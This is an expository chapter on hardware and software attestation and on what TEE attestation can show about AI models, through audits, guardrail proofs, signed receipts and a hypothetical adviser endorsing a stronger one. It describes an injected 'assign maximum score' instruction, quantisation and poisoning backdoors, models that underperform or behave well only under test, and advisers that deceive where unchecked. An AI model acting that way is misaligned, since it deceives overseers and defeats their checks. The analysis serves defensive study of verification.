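The computation treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial, such as $41x^2 + 17x + 58$. Horner's rule is a way to evaluate a polynomial without calculating the powers of $x$ separately:

$$41x^2 + 17x + 58 = (41 \times x + 17) \times x + 58$$

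The program starts with the first coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by $x$ and adds the next one. To keep the numbers short, it divides by a fixed prime number after each step and keeps the remainder. With the prime 97, a memory of three words gives these answers:

| Memory | $x$ | After the first step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 17, 58 | 5 | 28 | **4** |
| 41, 62, 58 | 5 | 73 | **35** |
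| 41, 17, 58 | 7 | 13 | **52** |

Malware in the second word changes the answer from 4 to 35. It could bring the answer back to 4 by also changing 58 to 27, but this works only when $x$ is 5. The malware can't work out the correction until it receives the challenge, when its response is already being timed. The two-digit register in the measured-boot example also followed Horner's rule, but $x$ was always 100, so the attacker could prepare a false measurement in advance.

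The full version scrambles each word of memory with a random number before using it:

$$H(v) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} (v_i \oplus s_i)\, x^i \bmod p, \qquad s_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} r_j (i+1)^j \bmod p$$

Here $v_i$ is a word of memory or a processor setting, $p$ is a large prime, and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. The tester sends $x$ and the $k$ random numbers $r_0$ to $r_{k-1}$. The program calculates each $s_i$ from these random numbers as needed, again by Horner's rule, and then discards it. The $s_i$ make the polynomial unpredictable even when memory is full of zeros, so malware cannot skip the predictable parts. The program also needs all $k$ random numbers at every step, so they have to stay in the registers, which leaves none free for malware.

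The challenge also has to be short enough to arrive all at once. If the coefficients came in several batches, malware could start rearranging the early ones before the rest arrived. That preparation can roughly halve the number of multiplications needed to evaluate a polynomial.

Gligor and Woo proved that no program can do better than Horner's rule in both time and memory, except with a tiny probability. Their proof applies to a simplified model of a computer in which every instruction takes one unit of time. The Horner's rule program needs $k + 22$ words of space and $(6k - 4) \times 6d$ units of time. With 16 registers to fill ($k = 16$), it needs 38 words, and 552 units of time for each coefficient.

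Malware that wants to survive the test has few options left:

| What the malware could try | Why it should fail |
|---|---|
| Guess the answer | The chance is 1 in $p$, or about 1 in 2 billion on a 32-bit machine |
| Stay in memory and fetch the missing contents from elsewhere | The extra instructions make the answer late |
| Use a shorter or faster program | The chance of a correct answer is at most 3 in $p$ |
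| Schedule an interrupt for later | The test program first switches interrupts off, and skipping that instruction changes the answer |
| Ask the network card for help | The card is busy with its own test |
| Ask a computer on the internet | The delay is much longer than the tester allows |

The devices have to run their tests together because an infected network card could otherwise copy malware back into a part of the machine that had just passed. A fast device that finished early could also help a slow one. The tester therefore gives the faster devices more work, such as going over their memory more than once, so that all the devices finish at almost the same time.

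For a 32-bit machine with up to 16 such devices, Gligor and Woo calculate that malware has less than a 1 in 8 million chance of surviving one round. A second round reduces the chance to less than 1 in 70 trillion. The polynomial leaves out a small part of each memory word, because $p$ must be slightly smaller than the largest number a word can hold. Once the machine is free of malware, the tester checks the rest with an ordinary hash of the complete words. The machine can then load an operating system from a known clean state.

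### What the proof assumes

The tester must be next to the machine and connected so directly that delays hardly vary. Gligor and Woo envisage a device plugged into the computer's main internal connection. Over the internet, ordinary variations in delay would hide the extra time malware needs, and a second computer could answer in the machine's place, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. The tester also needs truly random numbers, which don't have to be secret once the test begins.

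The most demanding assumption is that the tester knows how much memory each device has, what its processor can do and how fast it runs. If a dishonest maker included a hidden block of memory or a faster mode, malware could use it and still answer on time. The test therefore detects malicious software on hardware that matches its specifications, but doesn't show that the hardware matches them.

Real processors are also less regular than the model. Most have a cache, which malware could load with useful data before the test to gain time. Gligor and Woo's test program therefore disables or clears the caches first. Switching both caches off on their test board made the calculation 53 times slower, so the potential gain is large.

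The measurements cover only the speed of the polynomial, and no complete system was built. Covering 512 megabytes with 64 random numbers would take nearly 700 seconds, slightly faster than Pioneer's checksum on the same type of board. A laptop with 30 times as much memory would need hours at that speed.

### A working version

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. They tested a RockPro64, a small commercial computer with an Arm processor, and used a separate Raspberry Pi Pico to time its responses to the microsecond. Their system first restores a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a clean state, and then runs the timed test to show that nothing else survived.

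Small timing differences were hard to measure, so the test covered only the 192 kilobytes of fast memory on the processor chip and went over them 500 times, which took about 9.6 seconds. Malware that stays in this memory has to move some of the genuine contents to slower memory and fetch them back on every pass. This delays each pass only very slightly, but the delays add up over 500 passes.

Doku and Dinda simulated the smallest such attack, which moves a single word per pass, and ran each scenario 50 times:

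| Where the attack keeps the displaced word | Average extra time | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | about 4 milliseconds | 0% | 0% |
| A faster area meant for communicating with devices | about 1 millisecond | 0% | 0%, or 9% with one of three statistical tests |

Clean runs typically varied by less than 0.2 milliseconds, so even the faster attack stood out. But 50 runs are too few to establish a very low error rate, since a test that misses one attack in 20 would still catch 50 in a row about 8% of the time. It is also puzzling that Doku and Dinda report no false alarms for a statistical test that, by design, flags the most extreme 5% of clean runs.

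All the attacks in the experiment ran the standard program with a detour added. An attacker who found a faster way to do the calculation on this processor could use the time saved for detours. Doku and Dinda wrote their program by hand in the processor's own instructions and argue that no program could be faster, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Their argument is good, but Gligor and Woo's proof covers the simplified model, not this processor.

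After the fast memory passes the timed test, the program in it can hash the checkpoint in main memory and erase everything else there. When the timed test also covered all four gigabytes of main memory, a single pass took about 29 minutes.

The system needs a clean reference device to establish normal timing. The processor must also run at a constant speed, so a hot day or a power-saving mode could cause a false alarm. Devices that can write to memory on their own must be trustworthy or switched off. Doku and Dinda say in their introduction that the method would expose hardware implants, but their threat model excludes any change to the hardware.

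### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What it can rule out | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an open design | Backdoors that reviewers recognise | The factory built that design |
| Infrared pictures with self-tests | Large extra circuits and hidden memory blocks | The design is honest, and no small circuit can fake the self-tests |
| Electron microscope | Most swapped or added cells in the chip it destroys | The layout is honest, and other chips match the sample |
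| Diverse double-compiling | A trap in the compiler's binary | The source is honest, and the second compiler lacks the same trap |
| Timed polynomial | Malware in any device's memory | The hardware matches its specifications, and the timing is exact |

Infrared inspection and the timed test partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The timed test depends on the tester knowing how much memory a chip has, and an infrared picture can show whether the maker's figure is roughly right. But infrared could miss a few dozen bytes of hidden memory, and the timed test can't examine memory the tester doesn't know about.

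Both methods work best for someone with physical access to the machine, such as the owner of a password manager or an engineer inspecting a valve controller. The hospital can't point a camera at a cloud server or attach a timer to it, so the hospital would again have to rely on someone who had visited the data centre, and trust that nobody had altered the server since the visit.

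## What can attestation establish about an AI model that gives advice?

Suppose a hospital's managers ask an AI model on a rented server which drugs to order for the winter. If the server's attestation evidence is genuine and comes from the right machine, it can identify the software that produced the answer. It is much less useful for deciding whether to follow the advice.

### What a server can measure

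A model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Running a trained model to get an answer is known as inference, and it needs serving software. The operator usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each question. Many operators also add a guardrail, a program that checks questions or answers and blocks unsuitable ones. A server can hash all of these:

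| What the server hashes | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The server loaded this exact model | How the model behaves |
| Serving software | This program ran the model | Flaws in the program |
| System prompt | The operator gave these standing instructions | Instructions hidden in the user's own documents |
| Guardrail | This filter was in place | What the filter misses |
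| A question and its answer | The model gave this answer to this question | Other answers that the operator held back |

Weights need special treatment, because they usually load after the TEE's launch measurement is complete. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, handles them with a tool called Modelwrap. It divides the file of weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then combines the hashes until only one remains. With four blocks, in simplified form:

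$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hash of block $i$, and $r$ is the root hash. Changing any block changes $r$. To check block 3, the server needs only that block, $h_4$ and the combined hash of blocks 1 and 2, so it can check blocks as it reads them instead of hashing the whole file first.

Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* explains how the root hash $r$ gets into the evidence. The launch measurement covers the kernel's command line, which contains the hash of a configuration file, and that file contains $r$. The measurement therefore commits the server to one set of weights before it loads any of them.

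Modelwrap works with models whose weights anyone can download, so a user can run the tool on the public file and compare root hashes. Nobody outside the company can do this for a model with secret weights. The hash would still show that the model had not changed, but users would have to trust the company about which model it is.

A service can link individual answers to the hardware evidence by signing them. In Phala's *Confidential AI API*, the service generates a signing key inside the TEE when it starts, and the hardware's evidence includes the matching public key. The service signs every answer with the signing key, so a user checks the hardware evidence once and needs only an ordinary signature check for each answer.

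### What current services expose

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run AI models too large for an iPhone. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to examine, but allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to do so. Phones may therefore send requests to servers running a release that no outsider has inspected yet.

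Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software, ran the servers and certified their keys, which left users relying heavily on one company. An observer from another organisation monitors the checks on new servers, which provides some outside scrutiny. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres, using Intel's TDX, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Attestation there depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system, which helps establish whose machine produced the evidence.

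Apple built this system to protect privacy. A user can learn that the server runs published code and keeps no copy of the question. Apple protects the model's files against alteration in the same way as the code, but these measures don't assess the quality of the answers.

Tinfoil lets a user trace a model's weights to a particular public version, but other services expose less about the model. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked a live service that Venice offers as private inference. The measured claims did not cover the weights or the serving software. The operator could also have added a key for remote logins without the attestation showing it. The service recorded whether the next server in the chain passed its checks, but did not block the request if it failed. Bednar concluded that the attestation was useful evidence but proved less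 than the phrase "private inference" might suggest.

The largest providers offer users no such evidence through their ordinary interfaces. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none of them let customers verify that a model ran in a TEE, certified each complete answer, or signed the results of evaluations. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use these signatures to check where an answer came from.

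The technology for attested inference exists, so Ansari attributes the lack of it to the companies' product decisions and estimates that they could offer it within two to three years. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already published a technical approach. A purely mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but such proofs are still far too slow for large models.

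### A test score tied to one model

A hash becomes more useful if somebody has tested the model it identifies. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. It has three steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** This step is optional. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a TEE, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits. This is called quantisation. The TEE signs a record linking the hashes of the two versions.
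2. **Run the audit.** The developer and the auditor each check a TEE's evidence, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score.
3. **Answer users.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the audit record. Each answer comes with evidence linking the model, the question, the answer and the score.

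The prototype ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and quantised the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, some of which try to provoke harmful replies). For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on ordinary processors and the full-precision model on a GPU.

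| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

A token is a piece of text about four characters long. The enclave made little difference to the scores. With 500 questions, chance can easily move the MMLU result by two percentage points, and the difference between 2.4% and 2.6% toxic replies is one reply. The GPU scored higher on MMLU and XSum mainly because it ran the unquantised model and had room for longer texts.

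The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without an enclave, largely because it needed a bigger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the overall cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio compares the four cores without an enclave to the GPU. By their figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to bring this down to as little as five times.

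The optional first step lets a developer audit the small version and serve the large one, on the grounds that the two are close. The signed record shows that one came from the other, but they may behave differently. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%. A careful user would insist that the audit and the answer include the same hash.

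Users also rely on the auditor's choice of questions, which stay secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. A hospital therefore can't check whether the questions have anything to do with ordering drugs. The audit can also be no more reliable than the TEE that ran it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each user can choose which evidence to believe. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also makes the weights and the test easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the TEEs to get both.

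People are starting to put this idea into practice. Tinfoil (2026) describes a similar arrangement with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, in which an auditor's test runs on a laboratory's weights inside an enclave and only the agreed results come out.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

An audit has to be repeated whenever the model changes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a particular public guardrail was in use when an agent answered, and the method still works when the model changes. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and carry out tasks. Its developer may want to keep its instructions secret, and could falsely claim to run a guardrail.

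In this design, a public program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads the private agent into that program, and everything the agent receives or sends has to pass through it. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They then tried three kinds of tampering:

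| What they altered | Attempts detected | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | The measurement |
| A byte of the evidence | 100 of 100 | The signature |
| The answer shown to the user | 100 of 100 | The answer's hash |

These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work as they should. They don't check whether a harmful answer can get past an unaltered guardrail.

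The agent's replies and the guardrail's checks took 25% to 38% longer in the TEE. Jin and colleagues give an average increase of 34%, which matches their two measurements on ToxicChat, but the average across all four measurements is 30%. Producing the evidence took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost only $0.19 per hour, but that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the agent.

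The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Recall is the share of cases that a guardrail catches, and precision is the share of its verdicts that are right:

| Guardrail | Looking for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 54% | 59% |
| Loki | False statements | 81% | 71% |

Llama Guard 3 would miss 46 of every 100 unsafe messages. An unsafe answer that it missed would still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. A dishonest developer can also evade the guardrail deliberately, because its code is public and the developer can practise on a copy until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof with false advice. They warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

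The proof also covers less than a user might assume, because GPT-5.1 and the model inside Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside services. The TEE could show that the program sent the text to those services and acted on the replies, but it could not measure the weights that produced them.

### Formats for agents and their answers

Hospitals, banks and software companies need a common format for the evidence if they are to check one another's agents. Several people have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may write and which expire after six months unless someone renews them.

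*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) extends an existing standard for attestation messages. An agent's evidence could include a hash of its weights, a hash of its policy on inputs, the services it may call, and labels for its training data. If an agent uses several models, each model gets its own entry inside the agent's entry. If any of these fails, the verifier rejects the agent's whole entry unless its policy allows exceptions. The draft expired in August 2026.

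Some of these entries are much stronger than others. A TEE can hash the weights itself, but it can't determine from them which country the training data came from, so it can only pass on someone else's statement about that.

The other proposals concern individual answers. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026) defines a signed receipt for one request to one model, which links the model's hash to the hashes of the question and answer. It leaves chains of several models to later versions. Sharif's draft also covers earlier stages, with a series of signed records from the training data to the weights, the server and each answer. It excludes any check on how the model behaves.

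Even when every answer is fully authenticated, the operator can still delay answers, suppress them, or show only the convenient ones. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between authenticating an agent's outputs and making the agent independent of whoever runs it. The system it describes does the first. The paper reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, which the system would expose.

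Sardar and colleagues, whose work on relay attacks showed that evidence may not belong to the connection it arrives on, also say that people should not equate evidence about an agent with governability. By governability they mean whether the agent's authority and permissions still fit the task, whether someone is answerable for what it does, and whether people can still intervene. For example, if on Monday the hospital withdrew an agent's permission to spend money, the agent's weights, prompt and guardrail would all still match on Tuesday, and its evidence would be as valid as before.

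### Why the hash of a model doesn't describe its conduct

With ordinary software, a reproducible build can connect a hash to source code that people can read. Model weights have no such source because they are produced by training, and nobody can find out what a model will advise by reading billions of numbers. If a developer trains a model with a hidden flaw and publishes its hash, every honest server will load the flawed model and pass the attestation checks.

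Signed records of the training data do not close this gap. In Sharif's format, a developer can state how it screened the data and how many suspicious documents it found, but a screen can miss some documents. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of any size, and the example training set in the draft has 15 million documents. A developer could therefore sign an accurate record of data that had passed every screen and still have a model that gives harmful advice.

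Identical weights can also behave differently depending on their input. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. The agency would keep a signed record linking the original application, the cleaned-up text, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An applicant could hide the words "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. The system strips such text and logs the removal, but Bicakci accepts that no filter will catch every trick. If one got through, the record would correctly show that the approved model had produced the inflated score. Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

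### An adviser that recommends another adviser

The following hypothetical example is based on these results. A hospital has planned its drug orders for two years with the help of an AI adviser, A. Its managers are now considering a more capable adviser, B, whose plans are too complicated for them to check. They ask A to examine B, and A replies that B is reliable. They start following B's advice because they trust A.

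This looks like the start-up chain in AEGIS, where each level of software was sound if the level below was sound and had checked it:

$$\text{Sound}(B) = \text{Sound}(A) \wedge E_A(B)$$

Here $E_A(B)$ stands for A's endorsement of B. In AEGIS, the check compared hashes against a signed value, so any correct program would have reached the same result, and the software being checked could not influence it. A's endorsement, by contrast, is an opinion about something more capable than A, and B may be able to influence that opinion. The formula therefore holds only if "sound" includes being a good judge of other advisers.

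Assume that every TEE works and every connection is secure. Attestation could then show the following:

| Link | What attestation can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The managers rely on A | A has the same weights and instructions as for the past two years, and these weights got a known score in a known audit | That A judges other advisers well, or reports its judgement honestly |
| A examines B | The B that A examined has the same weights as the B that passed an audit | That A's examination could have found B's faults |
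| A's endorsement reaches the managers | It is A's answer to their question, and nobody altered it | That A would say the same if asked again |
| B advises the managers | The advice came from the weights that A endorsed | That the advice is good |

The evidence would look the same whether A was right about B, had been fooled by B, or had a hidden flaw that made it recommend B regardless.

It would also look the same if the operator had chosen the endorsement from several. Models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose A would endorse B only one time in five, and the company selling B asks ten times. The chance of at least one endorsement is

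$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The company can show the managers the favourable answer, with a genuine receipt, and leave out the rest. To prevent this, the managers could send A the question themselves, or require a complete record of A's answers. Sharif's format gives each answer a sequence number, which would help someone with access to the whole series notice gaps.

An AIR receipt covers only one model, so the managers must also check for themselves that A's endorsement applies to the version of B that gave the advice. The endorsement has to include the hash of B's weights, and the managers have to compare that hash with the one in the receipt for B's advice. If A endorsed only "the latest version of B", the company could change the weights the next day and the endorsement would still seem to apply.

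### Independent evidence about the first adviser

Everything after the first link depends on A's judgement, so the managers need some reason to trust it that doesn't come from A or B.

**An attested test result** could show how well A finds faults in other advisers. An auditor could give A a set of advisers, some with deliberately planted faults, and count how many of the faults it finds. The signed record would show that the A tested is the one the managers use. If A makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about $3/n$, or 0.6% for 500 cases. This bound applies to the real decision only if the test cases resemble it, and B may have faults of a kind that no auditor thought to plant. The test would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately do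 badly in evaluations. A model that can recognise a test could equally behave well only while taking one. Keeping the questions secret from its developer wouldn't prevent this, because the model still sees them during the test.

**A record of advice that people could check** would be closer to what the hospital needs. A has predicted drug shortages for two years, and the managers know which predictions came true. Signed receipts would be more reliable than their memory, because nobody could rewrite an old prediction or credit A with another model's. The receipts must cover all of A's advice, or the record may look good only because it leaves out failures. Updating A's weights would mean starting a new record or deciding how much of the old one still counts.

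A forecast of next month's shortages is much easier to check than a judgement about B. A may be good at forecasting and poor at assessing advisers. If A were dishonest, it could also give sound advice on everything the managers were able to check and mislead them only where they could not. A's record is therefore most persuasive if it includes cases where A recommended other advisers and people later found out whether it was right.

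The hospital could also use **a locally verified machine**, running A on a computer in its own building after examining the chips and clearing the memory with the methods in the previous chapter. It would no longer depend on a cloud company's guards, and no one could substitute another machine's evidence. This is practical only for small models. At 4 bits per weight, the Llama model in the audit prototype fills about 4 gigabytes, which is enough to make the timed memory test slow. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) notes that people who run models locally often have to settle for less capable ones. It proposes a protocol that would let a user send the work on an open model to an outside provider, keep the question private and still check the result. With either arrangement, the hospital could be more confident that A's own weights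 had produced the endorsement, but it would still need the test or the record to decide whether A was right about B.
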